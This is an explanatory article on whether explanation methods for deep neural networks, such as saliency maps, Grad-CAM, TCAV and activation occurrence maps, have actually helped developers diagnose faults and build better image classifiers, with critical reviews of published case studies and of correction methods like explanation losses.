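# Do model explanations lead users to improve deep neural networks?

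## What is a model explanation, and what would count as improving a model with one?

A model explanation is an output, usually a picture, meant to show a person why a machine-learning model makes its predictions. The best-known examples are heatmaps over photographs. Most of them concern deep neural networks, whose workings consist of millions of numbers that no one can interpret directly. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, a survey of the field by Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), lists several reasons for making such pictures: to understand a model, to debug and improve it, to compare it with others, and to teach.

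The hope that explanations will help people improve models goes back at least to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which argued that without a clear understanding of how and why image networks work, the development of better ones is "reduced to trial-and-error". Whether explanations have changed that depends on what people do after seeing them. They may find a fault, change the model and end up with a better one, or they may just feel surer of the model they already have.

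The relevant users are people who can change a model, such as its developers or a doctor whose corrections are used to retrain it. Studies of people who only receive predictions are still relevant to confidence, meaning how sure someone is of a model or of their own judgement of it, whether or not they are right.

### Networks, training and held-out data

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons, and a deep network has many layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation.

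The classic design for images is the convolutional network. Its layers contain filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the picture and give a high activation wherever a certain pattern occurs, such as an edge in an early layer or perhaps something like a wheel in a later one. A filter's activations across all positions form a feature map. The network in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a layer of 64 filters, goes on to layers of 256, and ends in 1,000 outputs, one score for each class of object in a training set of 1.2 million photographs.

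Training sets the network's weights automatically. A formula called the loss expresses the disagreement between the network's predictions and the correct labels as a single number. The backpropagation algorithm then computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights by small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. The developer makes the other choices, such as the number of layers, the size of the filters, the size of each step, and the training examples.

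A low training loss doesn't show that a network will do well on new data, because the network can memorise its training examples (overfitting). Developers therefore keep some data out of training, and usually split it into a validation set, for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set, for scoring the chosen version. A measured improvement is a better score on data used neither to train the model nor to choose the change.

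Even held-out data can mislead if it comes from the same source as the training data. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. Men made up 78% of the doctors and women 93% of the nurses, so a rule based on sex alone would have been right about 85% of the time. The network did well on validation images from the same search engine. At test time it reached only 82%, and its errors included classing female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The link between sex and job in these images is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in the cases the developers want the model to handle. A network that stopped relying on it could well score worse on the search-engine images, so readers need to know where the test data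 came from to judge a claim of improvement.

### What the pictures show

A saliency map is a heatmap over an input image that marks the regions which, according to some method, mattered to the prediction. Simonyan and colleagues proposed the simplest version, gradient saliency. Training uses derivatives with respect to the weights; gradient saliency leaves the weights alone and takes derivatives with respect to the pixels. If $S_c$ is the network's score for class $c$, the map value at pixel $(i,j)$ of image $I$ is

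$$M_{ij} = \max_{r}\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijr}}\right|$$

where $r$ runs over the red, green and blue channels. A bright pixel is one where a tiny change would move the score a lot. The whole map takes one backward pass through the network, so it is very cheap. It is also strictly local, since the derivative describes small changes around one particular photograph, and the result tends to be a scatter of dots. Selvaraju and colleagues object that pixel-level maps of this family come out nearly identical for different classes, so that in a photograph of a cat and a dog the map for "cat" looks much like the map for "dog".

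Their own method, Grad-CAM, works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to larger and more meaningful patterns but still keep track of position. It has two stages:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \qquad\qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for class $c$, $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, and $A_{ij}^k$ is its activation at position $(i,j)$. The derivative measures how the class score changes with a small increase in activation at that position. Averaging the derivative over all $Z$ positions gives one weight per feature map, $\alpha_k^c$, which represents how much that filter's pattern counts towards the class. The second formula multiplies each feature map by its weight and sums the results at each position. ReLU then sets negative values to zero, leaving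 only evidence for the class.

For example, two feature maps might have weights of 0.5 and −0.3. Where their activations are 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 1.7 and the heatmap highlights that spot. Where the activations are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.9 and the heatmap shows nothing.

For the networks in the original paper, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over the photograph, so each cell covers a sizeable patch. The map therefore shows which area mattered, but the viewer has to work out which property of that area mattered. A bright patch over a face could be due to the hair, the skin, a pair of glasses or a surgical mask.

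Feature visualisation doesn't use an input photograph. It starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step until it strongly activates one neuron, filter or class score. The result illustrates what that part of the network responds to in general. A single picture can mislead. In one case from *Feature Visualization* (2017), the image for a neuron contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When the computer had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, and fur texture was the better reading. The real photographs that activated the neuron included one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Other neurons respond to odd mixtures, such as cats, foxes and cars. The pictures also depend on constraints that the researcher chooses, because optimisation without constraints produces high-frequency noise that viewers can't interpret.

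Concept scores explain a network in terms of properties that people recognise, such as "striped", which a researcher matches to something inside the network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method, TCAV. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, an analyst runs photographs of striped things and random photographs through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, $v$, is the "striped" direction. For each zebra photograph, the method computes the derivative of the zebra score along $v$, which shows whether moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which it would.

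Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with fresh random photographs, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. This test does not handle concepts that occur together. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes a dataset in which vertical lines are red and horizontal lines are green. The score for colour is high there even when the network has learned to use the lines' orientation.

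All these methods work on a network that is already trained. A concept bottleneck model is instead built to score named concepts first and then predict from those scores alone.

A clear picture may still be an incorrect account of the network. Kim and colleagues cite research in which saliency maps from networks with randomised weights resembled those from the trained network. A person who finds such a map convincing is reacting to something other than what the network learned.

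### Five steps from explanation to better model

Selvaraju and colleagues later repaired their doctor–nurse classifier, and the repair shows every step needed to get from a visual explanation to a better model.

1. The user notices something. Grad-CAM maps were bright over faces and hairstyles.
2. The user diagnoses the fault, which means correctly naming what is wrong, as distinct from noticing that something is. The researchers concluded that the network was using sex as a cue. The heatmap could not establish that by itself, and the lopsided counts of men and women in the search results supplied the support.
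3. The user chooses a change. Some tools offer a suggested change, a specific alteration to the architecture, training settings, data or weights. Here the researchers decided for themselves to alter the data. They might have used an explanation loss instead, a training penalty that grows when the model's explanation disagrees with what a person marked as relevant.
4. The user carries it out. The researchers added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained.
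5. The change yields a measured improvement. Accuracy was 90% on what the paper calls a more balanced test set, against the earlier 82%. The main text does not make clear whether both figures come from the same images, which matters for how much of the gain to credit to the repair.

Choo and Liu (2018), in *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning*, similarly treat understanding, debugging and refining a model as separate research directions. Much work stops before refining the model. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a scale from 0 to 4. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, plausibly because a type of aneurysm typical of the moderate grade had a high concept score for the mild one. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less importance for mild cases. The paper reports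 no retrained model, so it doesn't show whether her correction would have helped.

A study's success rate can depend heavily on which outcome it measures. Suppose 100 developers each receive a faulty network and a set of explanations. Afterwards, 80 say they understand the model better, 50 can name the fault, 25 change the model, and 15 end up with a model that scores better on fresh test data. The success rate would be 80% on a questionnaire, 50% on a fault-finding test, and 15% on a test of the final models, or 60% if the researchers counted only the developers who made a change. All of these figures would be accurate, and an abstract could present any of them as evidence that explanations help developers. But the questionnaire measures confidence, and at least 30 of the 80 developers who said they understood the model better could not name the fault.

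A fault-finding test requires someone to know the right answer. Researchers often plant a fault so that they know it, but a network may not use a misleading cue planted in its training data. Kim and colleagues wrote captions into photographs of cabs, zebras and cucumbers, so that in some training sets the word "cab" appeared under every cab. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions and found that, for cabs, the networks had relied mainly on the picture, even when the caption always matched the picture in training. Without that check, the researchers would have marked down participants who correctly judged the caption unimportant.

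### Who supplies the evidence

The doctor–nurse repair is a demonstration by the explanation method's own inventors. It covers all five steps on a real network, which few other kinds of evidence do, and it shows that an explanation can lead to an improved model. It doesn't show how often other people would complete all five steps, because the inventors know how to read their own maps and choose which case to publish. In this instance, counting errors by sex would probably have revealed the same fault. Hohman and colleagues found in 2018 that papers on visual tools commonly offered example use cases of this sort, and that most papers from the AI research communities included no user study.

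In experiments with simulated feedback, researchers generate corrections from annotations already in the dataset instead of asking people for them. For example, if the dataset includes an outline of every bird, a program can mark everything outside the outlines as irrelevant in thousands of images without further human work. Such an experiment can show whether correct feedback improves a model, but not whether people would notice the problem or give the right correction. People also get tired and draw sloppy outlines, so the results are better read as what a method could achieve with a careful and tireless user.

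The remaining studies test people who did not build the method, and they vary a good deal in how closely they match the real job. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides evaluations into experiments with real experts on real tasks, experiments with lay people on simplified tasks, and numerical stand-ins that involve no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the evaluation should match the claim. By that rule, asking online workers which of two heatmaps looks better is a weak test of whether explanations help developers repair networks.

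Explainability papers rarely include a study of any kind with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability or interpretability. Of these, 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 (0.7%) had run one. A keyword search will miss some studies, and many of the papers may never have claimed to help anybody. But even if the true number of studies were several times higher, the share would still be below 10%.

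A study with people also needs a control group of developers who get the same model, data, time and list of errors, but no explanations. Developers routinely find and fix faults without heatmaps, and a change such as adding training data may help even if the diagnosis behind it was wrong. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) recommends testing a diagnostic aid by having doctors make diagnoses with its help and comparing their performance with a reasonable baseline. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a more demanding comparison with how much explanations from another human would have helped.

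Here are the invented developers again, now with an equally invented control group of 100:

| Out of 100 developers (invented) | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Say they understand the model better | 80 | 45 |
| Name the fault | 50 | 40 |
| Change the model | 25 | 21 |
| Improve it | 15 | 12 |

With a control group, the explanations account for 3 improved models in 100, rather than the 15 suggested by the figures without one. Chance alone produces differences of around 5 points in groups of this size, so the 3-point difference could be due to chance. Detecting a difference that small reliably (a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of finding it) would take about 2,000 developers in each group, while the 10-point difference in naming the fault would take fewer than 400. Comparing the average test scores of the two groups' models, instead of counting how many improved,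 may reduce the number needed. Even so, the need for such large groups probably helps explain why so many researchers stop at the questionnaire or the fault-finding test.

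## Have visualisations led researchers to better network architectures?

Visualisations have led researchers to better architectures in several published cases. The researchers looked at images of a network's filters, activations or errors, changed the architecture, retrained the network and measured a lower error. But in each case, the person who made the change had built the visualisation or belonged to the team that helped design it. Researchers also rarely tested whether they would have made the same change without the visualisations.

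### Smaller filters for AlexNet

The best-known case is *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus studied what the filters inside networks like AlexNet respond to. AlexNet, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues, had won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin. Entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes after training on 1.3 million labelled examples. Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which traces a single activation back to the pixels that caused it.

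The main obstacle is max pooling, a step that shrinks a feature map by keeping only the highest activation in each small region. Pooling discards the position of that activation, so nothing can reverse it exactly. The deconvnet gets round this by recording the positions, called switches, while the photograph passes forward through the network. It then works backwards:

1. Pick one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
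2. Undo the pooling by putting each value back at its recorded position.
3. Apply ReLU, so that no value is negative.
4. Apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value over the patch of the layer below that it came from.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each lower layer until the values reach the pixels.

The resulting projection looks like a fragment of the photograph, with the parts that contributed most to the activation drawn most strongly. Zeiler and Fergus put the nine strongest examples for each filter side by side. In one set, the nine photographs seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the filter was responding to grass in the background. As a check, they slid a grey square over some photographs. The feature map's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection, which is good evidence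 that the projections reflect what the filters respond to.

Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge that each picture shows only one activation, while a layer works with many at once. The method also relies on max-pooling switches. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the method produced no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of a network without max pooling.

When Zeiler and Fergus visualised AlexNet's first two layers, they saw that the first-layer filters responded to very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing, the false patterns that appear when something is sampled too sparsely, like the ripples in a photograph of a striped shirt. They traced the aliasing to the first layer's stride, which is the number of pixels a filter moves at each step. They reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7,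 and the stride from 4 pixels to 2. Pictures of the new network showed no aliasing and fewer "dead" filters.

The error also fell. The table gives top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's top prediction is wrong, and top-5 error, the share for which the correct label is not among its top five predictions. It also includes some changes that Zeiler and Fergus made without using visualisations, by resizing or removing layers to see the effect (an ablation study). The fully connected layers are those near the output, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer.

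| Network | Top-1 error, validation images | Top-5 error, validation images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as replicated by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| AlexNet without its last fully connected hidden layer | 40.0% | 18.4% |
| AlexNet with larger fully connected layers | 40.0% | 18.1% |
| Redesign after looking at the pictures | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Redesign with larger middle layers | 37.5% | 16.0% |
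| Redesign with larger middle and fully connected layers | 38.3% | 16.9% |

The measured improvement also appears on the competition's test images, where five redesigned networks together had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 16.4% for five AlexNets.

It's harder to say how much of the improvement came from the two changes that the pictures prompted. The redesign also added connections that AlexNet lacked in its third to fifth layers because Krizhevsky and colleagues had split it across two graphics cards. It also used a stride of 2 in the second layer. Zeiler and Fergus report no version in which they changed only the first layer's filter size and stride. Halving that stride also meant applying the filters at about four times as many positions, so the new network did more computation.

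The best change found by ablation, without visualisations, lowered top-1 error by 0.9 points, compared with 2.1 for the redesign. But none of the ablations changed the first layer's filter size or stride, so we can't tell from them whether trial and error would have found the same fix. Searching over four filter sizes and four strides would have needed 16 training runs. At about 12 days each on one graphics card, that is roughly half a year of computing, so the visualisations may have saved a lot of time in 2013. On current hardware the same search would be a small job. The visualisations also didn't show that the filter size should be 7 and the stride 2. Zeiler and Fergus write that they explored different architectures, but they don't say how many.

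### CNNVis and a network that stopped learning

Visualisation researchers then began to build interactive systems meant to make such repairs routine. In *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016) developed CNNVis over twelve months with six deep-learning experts, three of whom are co-authors. CNNVis groups neurons that respond to the same classes. For each group, the user sees either the image patches that most activate its neurons or a grid of their average activations for each class. Coloured lines between the groups distinguish positive from negative weights, and the user can recolour them to show how fast the weights are changing.

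In one case study, an expert used CNNVis to compare versions of a network that sorts small photographs into the ten classes in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The original had ten convolutional layers and an error of 11.33%. A version with twenty convolutional layers had a higher error, 14.77%, and CNNVis showed a possible reason. In several consecutive layers, nearly all the weights were positive. The inputs to these layers were never negative, so the outputs were mostly positive too, and ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, changed little. Together, the layers were close to a single linear function, which one layer could have computed. A version four times as wide as the original had an error of 12.33% and contained neurons that had learned nearly identical features.

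These explanations are plausible, but they didn't lead to a better network. The original already had the lowest error of all the versions, and the expert could have chosen it from the error rates alone. He commented that he can't tell from accuracy which layer to make narrower, but he can with CNNVis. He may well be right, but the case study doesn't include a network that was narrowed using CNNVis.

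Another expert did repair a network. He had changed the loss and the final activation function of the ten-layer original, and training had stalled at a low accuracy. In CNNVis he saw that below the top two layers the weights had almost stopped changing and nearly all of them were negative. In higher layers, more neurons had an activation of zero for every class. He worked out that each layer received only zeros and positive numbers, multiplied them mostly by negative weights and got negative sums, which ReLU turned into zeros. A neuron stuck at zero has a gradient of zero, so training could no longer adjust its weights.

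He fixed this with batch normalisation, which rescales the values going into each ReLU so that they are no longer mostly negative. The network then trained properly and reached an error of 9.43%.

The diagnosis is convincing because it accounts for all the symptoms and the remedy follows from it. The lower error is weaker evidence for CNNVis. In their introduction to convolutional networks, Liu and colleagues describe normalisation as a way to speed up training and make it less likely to get stuck, so a developer with a stalled network might have tried it without any diagnosis. They also don't report how the original network performs with batch normalisation added, so much of the gap between 11.33% and 9.43% may be the usual benefit of that technique.

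In CNNVis's favour, the expert said he had worked on this fault for a long time using printed debugging output and had given up. None of the other cases comes as close to a comparison with and without the tool. But he was one person with one fault, and he had already learned from his failed attempts before he used CNNVis. Liu and colleagues present their third case study, on improving a network that already works, only in an accompanying video.

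### Blocks and the order in which networks learn classes

*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) presents Blocks, a system for examining a network's mistakes. It is built around a confusion matrix, a grid in which each cell counts how often the network predicted the column's class for an image of the row's class. When similar classes are next to each other, the errors fall in square blocks along the diagonal. For networks trained on ImageNet, two blocks held more than 98% of the errors, one for natural things such as plants and animals and the other for artefacts such as vehicles. Both contained smaller blocks, such as one for dog breeds within the natural group.

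The researchers then watched the matrix while AlexNet trained. The two large blocks were visible after one epoch (one pass through the training images), while the finer distinctions took much longer. They also trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's activations to see what that layer contributed. Early layers could separate the broad groups almost as well as the output layer.

Alsallakh and colleagues therefore trained AlexNet's early layers directly on broad distinctions by attaching side branches to its convolutional layers. The branch on the first layer sorts images into three broad groups, later branches use more and narrower groups, and the errors of every branch add to the training loss. They removed the branches after training, so the finished network is no larger than AlexNet. Its top-1 error on the validation images was 34.33%, against 42.6% for the standard version,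 and its top-5 error was 13.02%, against 19.6%.

This is the largest gain of any case here, and Alsallakh and colleagues attribute all of it to the class hierarchy. Their comparison doesn't establish that, because the branches also feed an error signal straight into the early layers, which otherwise receive it only through all the layers above. The researchers expect this to help training and reduce overfitting. Testing branches that sort images into random groups, or into the original 1,000 classes, would show how much the hierarchy adds, but the paper reports neither test. It also doesn't make clear whether the standard AlexNet had the same training settings. That matters because the baseline is 19.6% here and 18.1% in Zeiler and Fergus's replication, a difference almost as large as the gain from their redesign.

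The idea of using a class hierarchy didn't depend on the display either. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, which already arranges them in a hierarchy, and researchers had proposed a hierarchical network called HD-CNN before Blocks. Blocks added evidence about which groups of classes each layer could separate. Alsallakh and colleagues credit this evidence for their larger improvement over HD-CNN, which is reasonable, though the two networks differ in other ways.

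Blocks also helped the researchers find faults in the data. About 5% of the classes had problems such as overlapping meanings ("sunglass" and "sunglasses, dark glasses"), and one photograph of a lion was labelled "monkey". When the researchers turned the validation images grey, performance on lifeboats fell by 84 points, because the lifeboats in the training images had a particular colour. They recommend adding greyscale copies or more varied examples, but the only network they report retraining is the one with the branches.

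It's unclear how well the approach works on newer networks. Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025), in *ChannelExplorer*, object that Blocks relies on early layers performing classification, whereas in many larger modern networks these layers only detect basic features for later layers to use. Their system works layer by layer. It plots images by the similarity of their activations, measures how far the active feature maps for two images overlap, and shows which feature maps respond only to certain classes. It also handles networks that generate images, such as Stable Diffusion. They highlight four uses, which are building a class hierarchy, finding mislabelled images, identifying what individual feature maps contribute, and locating internal states in Stable Diffusion. All four involve inspecting a model or its data. Going from inspection to a better architecture would take a further step,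 which debugging systems such as explAIner and iNNspector are also meant to support.

### Choosing the size of a layer by eye

Designers must also decide how many filters each layer needs. With too few, the network misses useful features, and with too many it wastes computation and may overfit. Several systems let the user judge this visually. In DeepEyes, the user searches a heatmap for filters that respond to every image or to none, as Garcia, Falcão and colleagues explain in *A Methodology for Neural Network Architectural Tuning Using Activation Occurrence Maps*. Neither kind helps to tell classes apart, so the user can shrink the layer. ReVACNN, designed for steering a network in real time, displays activations as they develop during training, according to Alsallakh and colleagues. *CNNPruner* (2020) applies visual analytics to pruning, which means deleting parts of a trained network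 to make it smaller. These accounts of DeepEyes and ReVACNN describe the displays but give no error rates for networks that users changed.

Garcia and colleagues do give such figures for their own method, published in 2019. For each filter $k$ and class $c$ it draws an activation occurrence map, which shows how often the filter responds at each position:

$$M^{k,c}_{ij} = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x \in D_c} U\left(a^k_{ij}(x)\right)$$

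Here $D_c$ is the set of training images of class $c$, $a^k_{ij}(x)$ is the filter's activation at position $(i,j)$ for image $x$, and $U$ is 1 if that activation is positive and 0 otherwise. Garcia and colleagues count positive activations instead of averaging them because a high average can mislead: if the next layer gives the filter small weights, even a large activation hardly matters. A second map shows how far the filter favours one class over the others, where $C$ is the set of classes:

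$$S^{k,c}_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{d \neq c}\left(M^{k,c}_{ij} - M^{k,d}_{ij}\right)$$

If a filter responds at some position in 90% of images of a handwritten 0 and in 10% of images of every other digit, its selectivity for 0 is 0.8. A filter that responds equally often to every digit has zero selectivity, even if it responds in 90% of images. The user removes filters that aren't selective for any class and keeps one filter from each group with similar maps. If two classes always activate the same filters, the user enlarges the layer, and if the last layer still doesn't separate the classes, the user adds another. After each edit, the user retrains the network and undoes the edit if accuracy has dropped too far.

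Garcia and colleagues made the edits themselves. In a network for handwritten digits, they cut the first layer from 16 filters to 5, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.96% to 96.93%. It rose to 97.69% after they also removed filters from the second layer. In a CIFAR-10 network, cutting the first layer from 64 filters to 20 raised accuracy from 80.54% to 81.20%, while cutting the sixth from 64 to 35 gave 80.43%.

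The networks shrank a good deal with little or no loss of accuracy, but the evidence that they became more accurate is weaker. The gain on CIFAR-10 is 66 of the 10,000 test images, and retraining the same network from a different random start might produce a similar gain. The smaller networks also received extra training, and the paper doesn't report the originals' accuracy after the same extra training. All the accuracies come from the test set, which may also have guided the decisions to keep or undo an edit.

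The paper also leaves out the most informative comparison, which is with a network whose filters were removed at random. Garcia and colleagues cite research in which pruned networks often did no better than networks of the same reduced size trained from scratch. If that holds here, the designer only needs to know how many filters to keep, and could find that out with a few trial runs.

The paper tests its selectivity measure by removing filters. Keeping only the filters selective for a class raised accuracy on images of that class, and removing those filters lowered it. But the rise could just reflect a bias towards the chosen class, since a network that labelled everything "cat" would score 100% on cats. The paper doesn't test its advice to enlarge layers. The maps suggested that the CIFAR-10 network needed more filters in its sixth layer or earlier to recognise cats and deer, yet the only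 edits to that network were removals, including 29 filters from the sixth layer.

### Would the changes have turned up without the pictures?

*CNNPruner* overstates the evidence when it says that earlier studies of this kind "have proved the effectiveness of visualization and visual analytics". Like the doctor–nurse repair, these studies show that a visualisation can lead to a better network, but not how often this happens. Nobody reports how often an expert studied the display, made a change that seemed sensible and got a worse network, although the undo step in Garcia and colleagues' procedure implies that this happens.

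*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) says a major limitation of visualisation methods is that the pictures are interpreted subjectively, typically by a method's own inventors. Alsallakh and colleagues, however, asked an outside expert about Blocks. He had developed several visualisation systems himself, and he thought it would be "incredibly useful". His comment is evidence of his confidence in the tool, but their paper doesn't report that he improved a network with it.

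A simple program might have worked as well as a visualisation for some of the changes. A script that counts zero activations in each layer would have flagged the stalled network in the CNNVis study, though someone would still have had to work out the cause. Garcia and colleagues argue that filter removal is hard to automate, because comparing every pair of filters on every image takes a lot of computation and there is no exact threshold for "too similar". But their method already reduces each pair of filters to one similarity score and each filter to one selectivity score. A program could delete the lowest-scoring filters one by one and stop when validation accuracy falls.

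Blocks provides the strongest case for using visualisations. A search over filter sizes, strides and layer widths would never find side branches trained on groups of classes, because it doesn't include them as an option. Someone has to think of them first, and a visualisation that shows an unexpected pattern may help. Visualisations are probably more useful for suggesting new design options than for choosing values such as filter size.

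Garcia and colleagues raise a different objection, that automated search leaves no room for the designer's experience. They also call an exhaustive search impractical for deep networks because of the resources needed to train even one. Both points are fair, but they don't show that a designer using visualisations finds better networks than a search program does. Testing that would mean giving both the same amount of computing time, and none of these papers reports such a test.

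## How can an objection to an explanation be turned into a change in the model?

A user who thinks a model is relying on the wrong cue can act on that mainly by penalising the explanation during training, adding training examples that contradict it, or removing part of the network's activations. Penalties and added examples have restored most or all of the lost accuracy in experiments where researchers planted a misleading cue, but results on real images are weaker. Nearly all of these experiments used simulated feedback.

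Ordinary labels can't convey an objection to an explanation. If a network recognises horses by a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture, it already gives the right answer, so training it on the label "horse" again won't correct the problem.

*Beyond Explaining*, a 2022 survey by Weber and colleagues, groups the methods by what they alter. According to *Towards a general framework for improving the performance of classifiers* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2024), the survey's categories are the data, the intermediate features (the activations inside the network), the loss and the model itself. Gupta and Narayanan also mention altering the gradient as it passes back through the network. Methods that act on a person's objection usually alter the loss, the data or the activations.

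### Penalising the wrong reason

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced an explanation loss that several later methods extend. It works as follows:

1. For each training image, someone supplies a mask, which is a grid with a 1 at every irrelevant pixel and a 0 everywhere else.
2. During training, the program computes how much a small change to each pixel would alter the network's output, much as gradient saliency does.
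3. It squares these gradients at the masked pixels, adds them up and multiplies the sum by a constant, λ.
4. It adds the result to the prediction loss, and training adjusts the weights to lower the total.

In symbols,

$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log\hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2$$

Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 if image $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives that class, $x_{nd}$ is pixel $d$ of the image, and $A_{nd}$ is the mask. The full version also includes a small, standard penalty on large weights.

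A model with two input features can show the effect. Its score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is a genuine feature and $x_2$ is a spurious one. A positive score means a positive prediction. For an example with a positive label and score $s$, the logistic loss is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$. A simplified explanation penalty is 0.1 times the squared derivative of the score with respect to $x_2$, which equals $0.1 \times w_2^2$.

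| | Weights (1, 2) | Weights (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the training input (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Logistic loss | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Explanation penalty | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total loss | 0.449 | 0.049 |
| Score when $x_2$ becomes −1 | −1 (wrong) | 3 (right) |

The two models have the same prediction loss but different penalties. The standard penalty on large weights would instead favour the wrong model, whose squared weights sum to $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, compared with $3^2 + 0^2 = 9$ for the right one.

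Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant pixels rather than enlarge those of relevant ones, because a relevant pixel can have a small gradient when the network is already confident, and nobody knows in advance how large its gradient should be.

λ is hard to choose because developers normally pick such a constant by validation accuracy, which is a poor guide if the validation images contain the same misleading cue. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the prediction loss and the penalty are about the same size. If λ is far too high, the labels have little effect on training and the network does no better than guessing.

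To test the method, the researchers put a grey square in a random corner of each image in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In the training images the shade of the square depended on the digit, and in the test images it was random. A small network that scored 96% on ordinary test digits scored only 55% on these. With the penalty, it recovered its ordinary accuracy. They had placed the squares themselves, so they could make every mask without anyone looking at a heatmap.

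The method doesn't need a mask for every image. In a test with tiny coloured images that two different rules could classify, masks for about 1,000 images (5% of the dataset) switched the network from one rule to the other. Fifty masks were enough when every training batch included the images with masks.

### Adding examples that contradict the explanation

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) turns the objection into new training data. Its algorithm, CAIPI, picks an example, predicts its label and shows the user an explanation from LIME. LIME alters parts of the input, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the parts that shouldn't matter. CAIPI then makes copies of the example with the same label but random or substitute values in those parts,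 adds them to the training data and retrains the model.

In the two-feature example, the user would mark $x_2$, and a copy might be (1, −1) with a positive label. The model with weights (1, 2) scores this copy −1, which gives a loss of 1.313, while the loss of the model with weights (3, 0) is still 0.049. The ordinary prediction loss is now lower for the right model, without any penalty. Because CAIPI changes only the data, it works with any kind of model.

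Teso and Kersting tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, after adding shaded squares like those Ross and colleagues used. Accuracy on test images with random squares was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy of each training image and about 85% with three or five. Ross and colleagues' explanation loss also reached 85%. The feedback came from a simulated annotator who never missed an irrelevant part. A developer who knew about the squares could have randomised them in the same way without seeing an explanation.

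The model also has to be able to represent the correction. On the coloured images, a linear classifier that spreads its weight over many features barely changed in response to the altered copies, while one that concentrates its weight on a few features moved clearly towards the intended rule.

Making the copies is easy when the cue is a square in a corner. It is much harder with the pictures of doctors and nurses, because no set of pixels shows a person's sex and nothing else. The developer would need new photographs or convincingly edited ones.

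### Removing a direction from the activations

A cue such as an overall colour tint has no location that a user could mark. But it may have a direction $v$ in the network's activations, which the developer can find as in TCAV, by training a linear classifier on images with and without the cue. The cue can then be subtracted from any activation $a$:

$$a' = a - \frac{v \cdot a + b}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

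The constant $b$ is part of the classifier. The new activation $a'$ lies exactly on the boundary between the two sets, so the classifier's output no longer indicates whether the image had the cue. Gupta and Narayanan use this formula in a method for measuring how much a concept matters to a prediction, but the same subtraction can suppress an unwanted concept.

Class Artifact Compensation, a family of methods by Anders and colleagues (2022), repairs networks by editing their activations. One version needs no retraining and suppresses the unwanted cue whenever the network makes a prediction. Another adds the cue to the activations of images that lack it and then retrains the later layers, so that the cue no longer helps to predict the label. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) puts such corrections in a cycle in which the developer finds a cue, locates it in the images, corrects the model and tests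 it again.

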